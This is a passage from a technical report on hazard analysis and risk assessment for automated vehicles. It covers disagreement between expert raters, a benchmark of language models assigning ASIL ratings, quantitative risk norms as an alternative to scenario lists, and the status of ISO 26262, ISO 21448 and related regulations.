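| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
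|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, two groups assigned ASIL C to a scenario in which a pod drives into a pedestrian, while the third judged that ordinary quality management was enough.

Comparing rounds 2 and 3 is the fairest test of the rules because the groups stayed the same. For each event, two of the three groups gave the same rating in round 2, without the rules, but all three gave different ratings in round 3, when they used the rules.

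The agreement on unintended braking in round 4 is also weaker than it looks, because the groups' differences canceled out. Two groups rated severity S1 and the third S2. ASIL A requires the class numbers to add up to seven, so the third group must have given a lower exposure or controllability class than the others. If three groups each picked one of three neighboring levels at random, they would all agree one time in nine, so one full agreement in eight attempts is not surprising.

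The engineers blamed gaps in the rules. For example, the workshop version left out the type of collision, so each group assumed its own. One group also said people from different countries saw severity and exposure differently.

Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because their own experts were almost certain that it was E4. For the pedestrian event, however, the groups' exposure ratings varied more than their severity or controllability ratings. Each group did give the same exposure ratings in round 3 as in round 2, but the rounds were less than an hour apart. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the variation to the exposure scale, since analysts can use either frequency or duration, and the border between "a few times a year" and "once a month" is unclear.

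### Rules that everyone can apply wrongly

The severity rules use the obstacle's type and speed and the pod's speed. The controllability rules use the pod's speed and braking power, the distance to the obstacle and the time to collision. Rules like these are attractive for a large catalog because software can apply them to every scene and will always give the same scene the same rating.

A rating can be wrong even when assessors agree on it. For a pod that brakes well, drives at under 11 km/h and is more than 6 meters from an obstacle, the published table gives C0 if the collision is one to two seconds away, but C1 if it is more than two seconds away. Having more time should not make harm harder to avoid. The engineers could not object, because the researchers had told them not to question the validity of the rules. A simple program could check such a table for reversals like this before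 anyone uses it.

A more fundamental problem is that the controllability rules mostly test whether the pod itself can stop, and so treat the system as its own driver.

Khastgir and colleagues revised the rules and planned larger workshops, but no larger test of this kind seems to have appeared. They also considered having a second team check each analysis independently, but rejected the idea as too slow and expensive for the car industry.

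### 3,000 cases of one malfunction

The benchmark *SAFARI* tests language models on a much larger set of ratings. It contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects, with details such as vehicle and supplier names removed. Every case involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, while the maneuver, road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users vary. Using one malfunction makes it easier to see how a model handles the scenario, but the results may not carry over to steering or braking faults.

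Certified functional safety engineers supplied the original ratings in HARA workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled their disagreements.

That is far better than in the pod workshop, but the two results are hard to compare. The reviewers had trained together on definitions and difficult cases, and they appear to have checked existing ratings instead of assigning new ones. The 90% covers written descriptions as well as ratings.

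Some agreement happens by chance, too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each rate 80% of cases QM. Chance alone gives 68% agreement on whether a case is QM, so 90% agreement means a kappa of 0.69. If they each rate 95% of cases QM, chance gives 90.5%, and 90% agreement is no better than guessing. This happens in practice. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental health chatbots, a model and human annotators agreed on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *SAFARI* gives no kappa, and QM is its most common ASIL.

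Nine language models each described the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. They then rated exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL, and proposed a safety goal and the time available to react to the fault.

The main score for the ratings is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it identifies. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table shows eight of the models, all given three similar solved cases before answering.

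| Assessor | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.495 | 0.221 | 0.182 | 0.260 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.405 | 0.214 | 0.169 | 0.259 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.456 | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.398 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.393 | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.087 | 0.164 |
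| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.471 | 0.210 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Simple rules | 0.444 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

These results are poor. If 60% of the cases were QM, a program that always answered QM would already score 0.19 for the ASIL. Newer models may do better.

When asked to write out their reasoning, the models more often made the dangerous error of rating cases with ASIL A, B or C as QM. The share of these cases rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the ninth model, Qwen3.5-122B, more than doubled its share of correct ASILs when it reasoned in writing, from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best result of all. *SAFARI* does not break down the false QM ratings by model. But because QM is so common, a model can raise its accuracy by answering QM more often while missing more of the events that need a safety goal, so a team that chooses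 software by accuracy alone might pick the wrong one.

*SAFARI*'s conclusion that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them is only partly true. When given solved examples, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for matching the experts' account of how the event unfolds was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original scale from 1 to 5.

The reference answers may be partly to blame. In one printed example, the experts describe a car on a downhill road, and the model loses credit for leaving out the road's characteristics, although the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

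### Why simple rules fail on exposure

The last row of the table is for a set of rules that doesn't use a language model. Severity is S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. For other road users, severity depends on the difference in speed: S3 for 30 km/h or more, S2 for 15 to 30 km/h, S1 for anything lower, and S0 for no difference. Controllability is C2 if there is no driver or if the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise.

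These rules outperform 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on severity and 13 on controllability, although they never assign C1 or C3. Some of their ratings are obviously wrong, such as S0 for a car following a truck at the same speed. The malfunction in every case is unwanted drive force, which could push the car into the truck.

The rules performed worse than all 18 combinations on exposure. They use only road type, weather and visibility, so a pedestrian crossing in front of the car gets the same exposure class as an ordinary car ahead on the same street. They also never assign a class below E2.

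More elaborate rules would help only up to a point. A scenario's speeds indicate how hard a collision would be, but its description doesn't show how often the scenario occurs. Both rules and language models need traffic data to determine that.

### How many drafts survive review

Published acceptance rates for drafts by language models vary widely. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) compared drafts by four language models with an expert worksheet for a process plant, and 19% to 37% of the drafted scenarios were valid. At those rates, engineers would have to reject or correct roughly 1,900 to 2,400 of 3,000 drafts.

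*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports better results for automotive systems. Language models read the components and signals from diagrams and rated each failure's severity, occurrence and detectability. Between 70% and 90% of the ratings were correct when compared with answers validated by experts. A risk assessment needs all three ratings, and if errors were independent, all three would be right in only 34% to 73% of cases.

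A draft that doesn't match the expert answer is also not always wrong, because experts overlook things too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that language models can help engineers get around their own confirmation bias, which has led them to miss many failures. (STPA is a hazard analysis based on systems theory.)

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* compared two groups of four engineers analyzing an automatic emergency brake. The group with a language model reached 100% "coverage" in 20 hours, while the group without one reached 80% in 100 hours. The paper doesn't explain what counted as 100%. Safety engineers supervised the model and corrected its output at each step, but the study measured only coverage and time, not whether the final ratings were right.

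Some of the ratings look doubtful. Ten of the 18 hazardous events are rated ASIL D, most of them because the brake fails to act or acts too late. ASIL D requires E4, which means the situation occurs on almost every drive, but these brake failures matter only when the car is about to hit something, which happens less often. The published table gives only the final ASIL, so a reader cannot tell how the group arrived at it.

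### What a reviewer can catch

Missing events are the hardest errors to find by reading, because a reviewer sees only what is in the catalog. Software can help by listing every pair of scene and deviation and requiring either an entry or a reason for leaving it out. The reviewer can then check the pairs without entries. This method doesn't find events whose scene is missing from the catalog.

Two independent lists of hazardous events give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. If one team finds 40 events, another finds 45, and 36 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 45 / 36 = 50. Together the teams found 49, so about one is missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same events, as two runs of the same language model probably would.

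Wrong ratings are easier to catch when they are too high. A safety goal takes the highest ASIL among its events, so if software wrongly rates 10 of the 1,000 events under one goal as ASIL D, the whole goal becomes ASIL D. But a reviewer can find the mistake by checking only the events rated ASIL D.

A rating that is too low does no harm if another hazardous event under the same safety goal has the right one. That safeguard is lost if software makes the same mistake in every similar scene. Suppose a catalog has 3,000 entries, of which 600 deserve ASIL A, B or C, and software wrongly rates 14.9% of those 600 as QM. About 89 dangerous entries would then be among the almost 2,500 rated QM. Checking a random sample of 100 QM entries would take about eight hours, at five minutes each, and would have a 97% chance of turning up at least one of the 89. But finding all of them could mean checking every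 QM entry, which would take more than 200 hours.

Comparing a model's ratings with expert ratings does not reveal when a correct rating has a bad rationale. Suppose a model rates an event C1 because the speeds are low, when the real reason is the long gap between the vehicles. The rating would be wrong if someone reused it for a shorter gap. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool, built on language models, that was also used to analyze itself. The hazards it listed for itself included made-up or misapplied safety standards and undisclosed differences between runs.

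Reviewers may miss such rationales because thousands of fluent paragraphs are tiring to read. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* recommends fixed formats and checkpoints instead. In the institute's HARA Assistant, an engineer corrects a description of what the system should do, then reviews a structured list of hazards before getting proposed ratings. If the format also has fields for the assumed gap, reaction time and braking, software can recalculate the outcome and flag any rating that doesn't fit. The engineer still has to judge whether the assumptions are realistic.

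### When the experts disagree

The pod workshop shows that a mismatch with one expert rating may be only weak evidence of an error. If a benchmark had used any one group's first-round ASILs as the correct answers, the other two groups of experts would have scored zero.

One of the model errors reported in *SAFARI* is also debatable. A car approaching an intersection at 40 km/h is slowing down, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 meters ahead. The experts rated the scenario C1, which leads to ASIL B, while the model's rating was C3, leading to ASIL D. *SAFARI* attributes the error to the model not accounting for the available distance.

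A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows down at 6 m/s² would normally need 27 meters to stop. But if the malfunction accelerates the car at 2 m/s² until the driver reacts, the stopping distance is about 35 meters, and the car hits the person. If the driver reacts in one second, which is plausible with a foot already on the brake, that distance falls to about 26 meters. The experts may be right, but the example doesn't include evidence that 99% of people would avoid the harm, as C1 requires.

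Assessors may disagree most about the scenarios with the highest stakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated chatbot responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes cases, and the disagreement was systematic because they held different views of what such a system should do. Nobody has shown that automotive experts behave the same way. If they do, having a senior engineer settle the rating gives each scenario a single label but hides a disagreement that developers should know about.

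Software can also rank risks in the same order as experts but be wrong by a constant amount. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models tended to rate cybersecurity risks higher when human experts did, but their ratings were lower overall. In a HARA, software that always chose one controllability class too low would correlate perfectly with the experts' controllability ratings but lower most ASILs by one level.

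High agreement between software's ratings and human labels mainly shows that the software has learned the labelers' conventions, which is useful for a company that wants its catalog rated consistently. A fair target for the software is the level of agreement between independent experts on the same cases. Benchmarks should report that level separately for each rating and correct it for chance.

Checking whether the ratings are right requires outside data. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose training neural networks on accident data to determine severity, exposure and controllability, though they have not tested the idea. Accident records are a reasonable source for severity but a misleading one for controllability, because they leave out people who avoided a crash.

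*Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compared the ratings of 15 experts with the judgments of 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulator scenarios of partly automated driving. A similar study for a driverless vehicle would need to test the drivers behind it and the pedestrians in front of it, because the vehicle has no driver of its own.

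## Should limits on accident rates replace the list of scenarios?

One way to avoid disagreements between assessors over how to rate scenarios is to stop rating them. Warg and colleagues propose first setting limits on how often an automated vehicle may hurt people, then requiring the developer to show that the vehicle stays below those limits. They call the set of limits a quantitative risk norm and want it to replace both the HARA and the corresponding analysis in ISO 21448.

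### Two objections to the HARA

Warg and colleagues have two main complaints besides the objection that a vehicle's decisions change its exposure. The first is about completeness. ISO 26262 requires a complete set of safety goals, meaning that a vehicle that meets them all is functionally safe. This is feasible for an ordinary function, because drivers expect only a few things of it and the relevant situations are limited. An automated vehicle has to cope with whatever happens on the road, so the list of situations is practically endless unless its operational design domain is very narrow.

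The second complaint is that analysts can't identify hazards without knowing what driving decisions the vehicle will make. Weak brakes, for example, may not endanger anyone if the vehicle detects them and adjusts its driving. The intended function doesn't help either, because driving safely from A to B doesn't specify a fixed braking performance from which the vehicle could deviate.

The completeness objection is stronger. Graubohm and colleagues' six deviations avoid much of the difficulty with hazards, since "fails to brake when it should" is dangerous whatever the condition of the brakes. But analysts still have to specify when the vehicle should brake, which requires describing the desired behavior in every scene, and the list of scenes is still endless.

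### From a risk norm to safety goals

The developer begins by sorting consequences into classes and setting a maximum frequency for each. The proposal's example has three classes for injuries, up to fatal ones, and three for less serious consequences, such as damaged bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. Warg and colleagues don't suggest any figures because they consider what is safe enough to be an open and partly political question.

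Next, the developer divides all conceivable incidents into types that do not overlap. Most types are defined by the other party and a range of impact speeds, or by the other party, a distance and a speed if nobody is hit. Other types cover incidents that the vehicle causes among other road users without being hit itself. For now, the method treats a crash with more than two parties as several two-party crashes.

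An accident type is useful only if analysts can estimate its consequences and engineers can design for it. A boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed, but separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would be too fine a distinction. A separate type for pedestrians with hemophilia would be pointless because the vehicle's sensors can't detect the condition.

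The developer then gives each type its own maximum frequency, so that the contributions stay within the norm:

Σₖ fₖ × pₖⱼ ≤ Fⱼ for every consequence class j,

where fₖ is the maximum frequency of incident type k, pₖⱼ is the share of those incidents that end in class j, and Fⱼ is the limit for that class. Each incident type becomes one safety goal, and fₖ takes the place of the ASIL.

A risk norm removes the splitting problem that affects exposure ratings. Anyone who divides an incident type into 15 narrower types also has to divide its share of the budget, so the total stays the same.

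### A collision at walking speed

One incident type in the proposal is a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at less than 10 km/h. Suppose 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Warg and colleagues use the same split as an illustration, and the other numbers here are invented. All frequencies are per million hours of driving.

| | Light injuries | Moderate injuries |
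|---|---|---|
| Limit in the risk norm | 10 | 2 |
| Used by all other incident types | 3 | 0.8 |
| Left for low-speed collisions | 7 | 1.2 |
| Share of low-speed collisions | 70% | 30% |
| Low-speed collisions allowed | 10 | 4 |

The stricter column determines the safety goal, which is to keep such collisions below 4 per million hours. At that rate, they cause up to 2.8 light and 1.2 moderate injuries per million hours, which uses up the budget for moderate injuries but not the one for light injuries. For a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 4,000 hours a year, the goal permits 16 of these collisions annually.

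If engineers find the goal too hard to meet, they can shift the budget. If moderate injuries from all other incident types were cut from 0.8 to 0.2, the allowance for low-speed collisions would rise from 4 to 6.

The split needs good evidence. If 40% of the collisions caused moderate injuries instead of 30%, the total for that class would be 2.4, a fifth above the limit, even though the vehicle met every safety goal. This could happen if the service moved to a district with many elderly residents. Warg and colleagues expect the shares to come from accident research and national injury databases. That is realistic for common collisions but harder for new kinds of vehicle.

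### One budget for every cause

A collision counts toward the limit whether a programming error, a broken part or a blinded camera caused it. Warg and colleagues see this as a way to combine functional safety and SOTIF in one analysis.

They also want to replace some of the rules for passing ASILs down to components. Under ISO 26262, engineers can break down an ASIL A safety goal into ASIL A requirements for thousands of software elements, and the goal's rating stays the same however many elements could violate it. Frequencies add up across elements. If 1,000 elements could each cause a violation once in 100 million hours, together they could cause one every 100,000 hours.

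Frequencies also let engineers count the benefit of redundancy among components of modest reliability. Three sensor systems that each miss one pedestrian in 100 would all miss the same one only once in a million cases if they failed independently, but often they don't. Suppose 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, where each system misses half of them. Even if the systems were otherwise perfect and their misses in fog were independent, all three would fail together about once in 800 cases. A numerical budget makes it easy to state what redundancy has to achieve, but someone still has to identify conditions, such as fog, that make the systems fail together.

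### Complete by definition

Warg and colleagues claim that their safety goals are complete. This is true in a narrow sense, because every collision has another party and an impact speed, so it fits somewhere in the classification. A 2025 follow-up, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, adds a category for all "other" losses. This is possible because accidents, unlike hazards, don't depend on how the vehicle works.

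The catch-all category also needs a limit, and it is hard to see how anyone could predict the frequency of events that nobody has described. Even a complete list of accidents contains no information about how they happen. A developer who has to show a rate below 4 low-speed collisions per million hours must still think of pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, children chasing balls and workers kneeling beside cars.

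*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* shows where the scenarios return. This 2022 paper applies a risk norm to collisions with pedestrians at different impact speeds. The probability of hitting a pedestrian who appears must not exceed

p = T_exposure / T_norm,

where T_exposure is the average time between such encounters and T_norm is the minimum average time between collisions. A limit of 4 per million hours makes T_norm 250,000 hours. If a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path every 50 hours in the city, the vehicle may hit one in 5,000 of them. On a motorway where this happens every 25,000 hours, it may hit one in 10. The developer therefore needs exposure figures for each type of road, and has to know what counts as stepping into the vehicle's path.

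Gyllenhammar and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their safety argument requires models of how often dangerous events occur and how other road users react, and they assume the developer has considered every statistically relevant event. They say that 11 of the argument's 20 goals still involve open research questions.

Warg and colleagues had said from the start that scenario analysis would still be useful for working out how to meet the limits. So a risk norm can replace the scenario list as the source of safety goals, but the developer still needs the list as evidence. A gap in the list then matters less than in a HARA, where an overlooked scenario can mean that a safety goal is missing. Under a risk norm the goal exists anyway, and accidents from the overlooked scenario count against it once the vehicle is on the road. That is an advantage, although the gap becomes visible only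 after people have been hurt.

The new goals are also less useful to designers. A safety goal from a HARA can specify a minimum braking performance or how quickly the vehicle must handle a fault. A goal such as "fewer than 4 collisions per million hours" specifies neither, so engineers have to work out both later.

### Showing that a rare event is rare enough

Test driving alone can confirm only the less strict limits. If no collision occurs, a developer needs about 3/f hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f. For the low-speed collisions this is 750,000 hours, or almost four years for 100 test vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year. If the limit for deaths were one in 50 million hours, the same fleet would need 750 years.

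Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the American average as about one death per 74 million miles. Showing that a vehicle does at least as well would take some 220 million miles without a death. A large fleet can cover that distance, but only after deployment, and its software will change many times before it does. It is unclear how many of the miles driven with earlier versions would still count.

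Developers can shorten the proof by dividing it into parts. They can measure how often pedestrians step out, which doesn't require the automated vehicle, and then test how the vehicle responds. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose crash statistics as a check for rare events missing from the data, but accept that some have not happened yet.

Simulation can help with the second part. Ordinary random simulation needs around 100 million runs to estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%, because almost every run ends harmlessly. Subset simulation instead works toward the accident in stages. It might first find the tenth of runs in which the vehicle comes closest to a pedestrian, then vary those runs and keep the closest tenth again. Six such stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a million.

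*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2026) obtained injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random simulation with less than a thousandth of the samples. This solves the problem of computing time, but it can't correct a simulation in which pedestrians behave unrealistically. People may also trust a very precise estimate from such a simulation more than they should.

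Developers could also predict the rate of deaths from the rate of minor crashes, which are more frequent. Koopman and Widen doubt that the prediction will hold when a faulty software update, or a power cut that disables the traffic lights, makes many vehicles fail at once. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Simultaneous failures also make the 3/f calculation too optimistic, because it assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

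### Who gets hurt

A fleet can stay within every limit and still distribute harm in a way nobody would accept. Warg and colleagues give the example of children, who may be harder to avoid than adults. The inequality would allow a developer to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children.

Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They argue that the risk to vulnerable groups should not rise even if the total risk falls. These groups include road workers, people with limited mobility and people with darker skin.

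A developer could write this into the norm by adding a limit for each group, based on the harm that group suffers today. The vehicle wouldn't have to sort pedestrians by skin color, which few people would want, though this seems to conflict with the rule that incident types should be ones the vehicle can distinguish. Testers can compare detection rates across groups instead, and investigators can record who was hit.

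Setting a separate limit for a small group requires more testing. If the limit for children is one twentieth of the limit for all low-speed collisions, confirming it takes 20 times as much driving, or 15 million hours without a low-speed collision involving a child. For small groups, a limit on how often the vehicle fails to detect someone in a test would be far easier to check than a limit on injuries.

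Averages can also hide bad conduct. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge a crash by its own facts, and a driver who has saved many lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, which would count as a success under a risk norm, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. The obvious remedy is a separate requirement to comply with traffic rules, which applies however far accident rates are below their limits.

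Stating a permitted number of deaths will strike many people as cold. Warg and colleagues anticipate this and reply that ISO 26262 also accepts some risk, only less openly. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that German rules also avoid acknowledging risk, with wording that suggests vehicles could operate without any hazard. Civil aviation, by contrast, sets numerical targets for failures whose effects it classifies as major or worse, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*.

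### Keeping the scenarios and adding numbers

In *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2020), the German researchers Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues keep the tables of hazardous scenarios but cover faults and SOTIF together. They developed the method with German manufacturers in the PEGASUS project and tried it on the Highway-Chauffeur, a hypothetical motorway system.

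Analysts combine basic scenarios and maneuvers with guide words. For instance, "approach" combined with "too late" might describe a car that brakes late behind a slower one. Analysts use a second table to examine the inputs, calculations and outputs of each part of the system. They also record whether a human driver would struggle in the same conditions, which helps separate new dangers from familiar ones.

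The analysts then look for combinations of conditions that could cause the failure, using fault trees that include the surroundings as well as the system. In one such combination, fog weakens the laser sensor and the poor light at a tunnel entrance weakens the cameras. A slow car then cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar. Experts who looked at one sensor at a time could easily miss this combination.

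To estimate the risk, Kramer and colleagues multiply the probability of each condition by the probability that it leads to an error. They leave out controllability. Suppose each of the three conditions has a probability of 1% per hour of driving. If nobody knows the error rates, the analysts set them to 1, and the result is one in a million per hour. If a regulator allowed only one in 10 million, the product of the error rates would have to be at most 0.1. The sensor teams could meet this limit if the laser sensor failed in half of the foggy cases and the cameras failed at a fifth of the tunnel entrances.

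This gives engineers a concrete target for each sensor, which a limit on collisions does not. But the method uses the product as an upper limit, and the true probability can be much higher if fog and poor light tend to occur together.

When the risk is too high, the developers have four kinds of countermeasure:

- technical safety measures, such as redundant sensors
- a narrower operational design domain
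- more cautious driving
- changes outside the vehicle, such as better roads or new laws

A countermeasure can create new hazards, so the team repeats the affected parts of the analysis until the risk is tolerable. Werling and colleagues' later framework works in much the same way. It allows a hazard to go without countermeasures only if that hazard accounts for a small fraction of the total permitted risk.

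The completeness objection by Warg and colleagues also applies to these tables, but their own method needs the same knowledge to prove that the developer has met the limits. The two approaches could be combined, with a risk norm supplying the tolerable level that Kramer and colleagues expect from regulators and the scenario tables supplying part of the evidence that the norm lacks.

### An explicit estimate of the risk

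*Risk Management Core* comes close to such a combination. It starts with a scenario catalog, known sources of hazards and a level of acceptable risk. Analysts estimate the vehicle's actual risk, compare it with the acceptable level and specify countermeasures, then repeat these steps until the estimated risk is acceptable. Unlike an ASIL, the result shows how much risk there was, how much each countermeasure removes and how reliably it has to work. The paper doesn't claim that the catalog is complete.

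In its example, the rules of an automated van require it to stop if a pedestrian is near the crosswalk ahead. A pedestrian who crosses the road some distance before the crosswalk doesn't trigger the rule, so the van drives on and may hit them although nothing has malfunctioned. Someone has to translate "drive safely" into rules like this one, and the rules can be wrong. This is a problem for Warg and colleagues, who argue that an automated vehicle needs no separate analysis of its intended function because "drive safely" is safe by definition.

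The paper then estimates the risk for 1,000 vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day. It assumes three near misses per van per year at crosswalks and one death for every 3,000 near misses. The fleet would then cause one death a year in about 8 million operating hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For human drivers, the paper uses one recorded death at Berlin crosswalks in six years and about 359 million driving hours a year, which gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the vans' estimated rate is about 270 times as high.

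The paper gives the annual distance driven in Berlin as 8.623 million kilometers, which can't be right. At 24 km/h, that is only about 359,000 hours, which would make human drivers nearly four times as dangerous as the vans, and the vans would pass. The distance should presumably be 8.623 billion kilometers, which is plausible for a city of that size and matches the published result. Readers can find this error by redoing the arithmetic, which they couldn't do if the paper gave only an ASIL.

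The human figure is also very uncertain because it rests on a single death. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be more than five times as high, but the vans' rate would still be far higher. To reach the human level, a countermeasure would have to prevent about 99.6% of the deaths, so even a perfect pedestrian detector would not be enough if it were unavailable 1% of the time.

### Whether developers use such limits

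Most of the later work on the risk norm comes from Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, and its university partners. They want the vehicle to apply the norm while driving. The doctoral thesis *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, 2025) proposes that the vehicle make only decisions known to keep the expected accident rates within the limits.

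A poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, shows how limits on accident rates would work when a pedestrian might step into the road. Braking hard protects the pedestrian, but a car behind may then hit the automated vehicle. If no car is behind, the vehicle can plan to brake harder and may therefore drive faster within the same limits. The calculation uses the frequency of such events, the chance of avoiding a collision and the severity of the outcome, so it still includes exposure, controllability and severity, expressed as numbers.

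In July 2026, *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) extended this to several levels of injury, but its evidence is still a simulation with one pedestrian and one following car. The 2025 safety argument also leaves a trial in an industrial setting to future work, and none of these publications describes a production vehicle that relies on a risk norm.

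Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, uses accident rates as one test among several. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes 12 criteria that the company reviews before it approves a new version of its system. For one of them, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares these rates with a benchmark for human drivers. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out. The paper doesn't include the targets.

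The other criteria cover much of what an accident rate leaves out. Waymo still analyzes hazards, and it tests groups of scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict. It checks compliance with traffic rules and reviews how the vehicles behave around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. It also tracks how often it finds new scenarios that could cause severe injuries, which gives some indication of how many it has not yet found.

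Favarò and colleagues say they combine these methods because a fully quantitative total of the risks from all sources is "not currently achievable". A risk norm depends on such a total, since the developer has to add up how much each type of incident contributes to each class of injury.

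## What do current standards and regulations require?

Standards bodies and regulators have not settled on one method either. Most of their documents call for some form of hazard analysis, a set of scenarios and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but leave much of the method to the manufacturer.

Standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. For example, a carmaker may require its suppliers by contract to follow ISO 26262. Regulations bind anyone who wants a vehicle approved in a jurisdiction where they apply.

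| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards caused by faults | Voluntary; under revision |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safety of automated driving systems | Voluntary |
| ISO 34502:2022 | Scenario-based evaluation | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases | Voluntary |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | Binding in the EU |
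| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted; takes effect through national law |

### The revision of ISO 26262

At least part of the third edition of ISO 26262 is now a Draft International Standard. According to the Serbian standards institute, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on Part 10 on 14 October 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. The institute gives the same date for ISO's draft of Part 5, on hardware.

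Part 3, which contains the HARA, has probably reached the same stage, but *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a working draft. The page also retitles Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", which matches the titles of the parts on system, hardware and software development. The new title doesn't show whether the HARA itself will change, and the standards bodies' project pages describe no such change. The scope of the Part 10 draft still covers malfunctioning behavior and excludes a system's nominal performance.

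In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024), who heads functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, expected the next edition of the standard to be published in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. Ward also raised the question of what counts as the item, which affects any HARA over a catalog. The standard was written with separate systems such as brakes and steering in mind, but new vehicles increasingly run many functions on a few central computers, which makes the item less clear. If three teams each define their own item, they may pair the same catalog with overlapping malfunctions and rate the same crash three times.

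The draft of the new edition of ISO 26262 exempts systems already under development when ISO publishes it, so a project that starts now can finish under the 2018 edition.

### Hazardous events without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, and ISO 21448 covers cases in which it isn't. ISO (2022) took the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so under its definition a hazard can exist without a fault.

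Dangerous behavior needs a trigger in the scenario, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. This condition exposes a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The sign is part of the triggering condition, and the system's poor ability to classify objects is the insufficiency.

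The team first identifies the hazards, evaluates their risk and sets acceptance criteria. It then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and changes the function where necessary. It tests known scenarios and estimates the risk from unknown ones. After release, it monitors the vehicles for new problems.

The risk evaluation reuses severity and controllability. If nobody could be hurt or everyone could easily control the event, the team needs no acceptance criterion for it. The team uses exposure later to work out how often the vehicle may misbehave.

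No ASIL follows, because an ASIL determines how strictly engineers must guard against faults, and low sun can still blind a camera built to ASIL D. The team instead needs two other things:

- An acceptance criterion, which states what level of risk is reasonable. It can be a number, such as one accident in a given distance, or a comparison. For an unwanted steering correction, the standard suggests comparing the effect on the car's path with that of a gust of wind.
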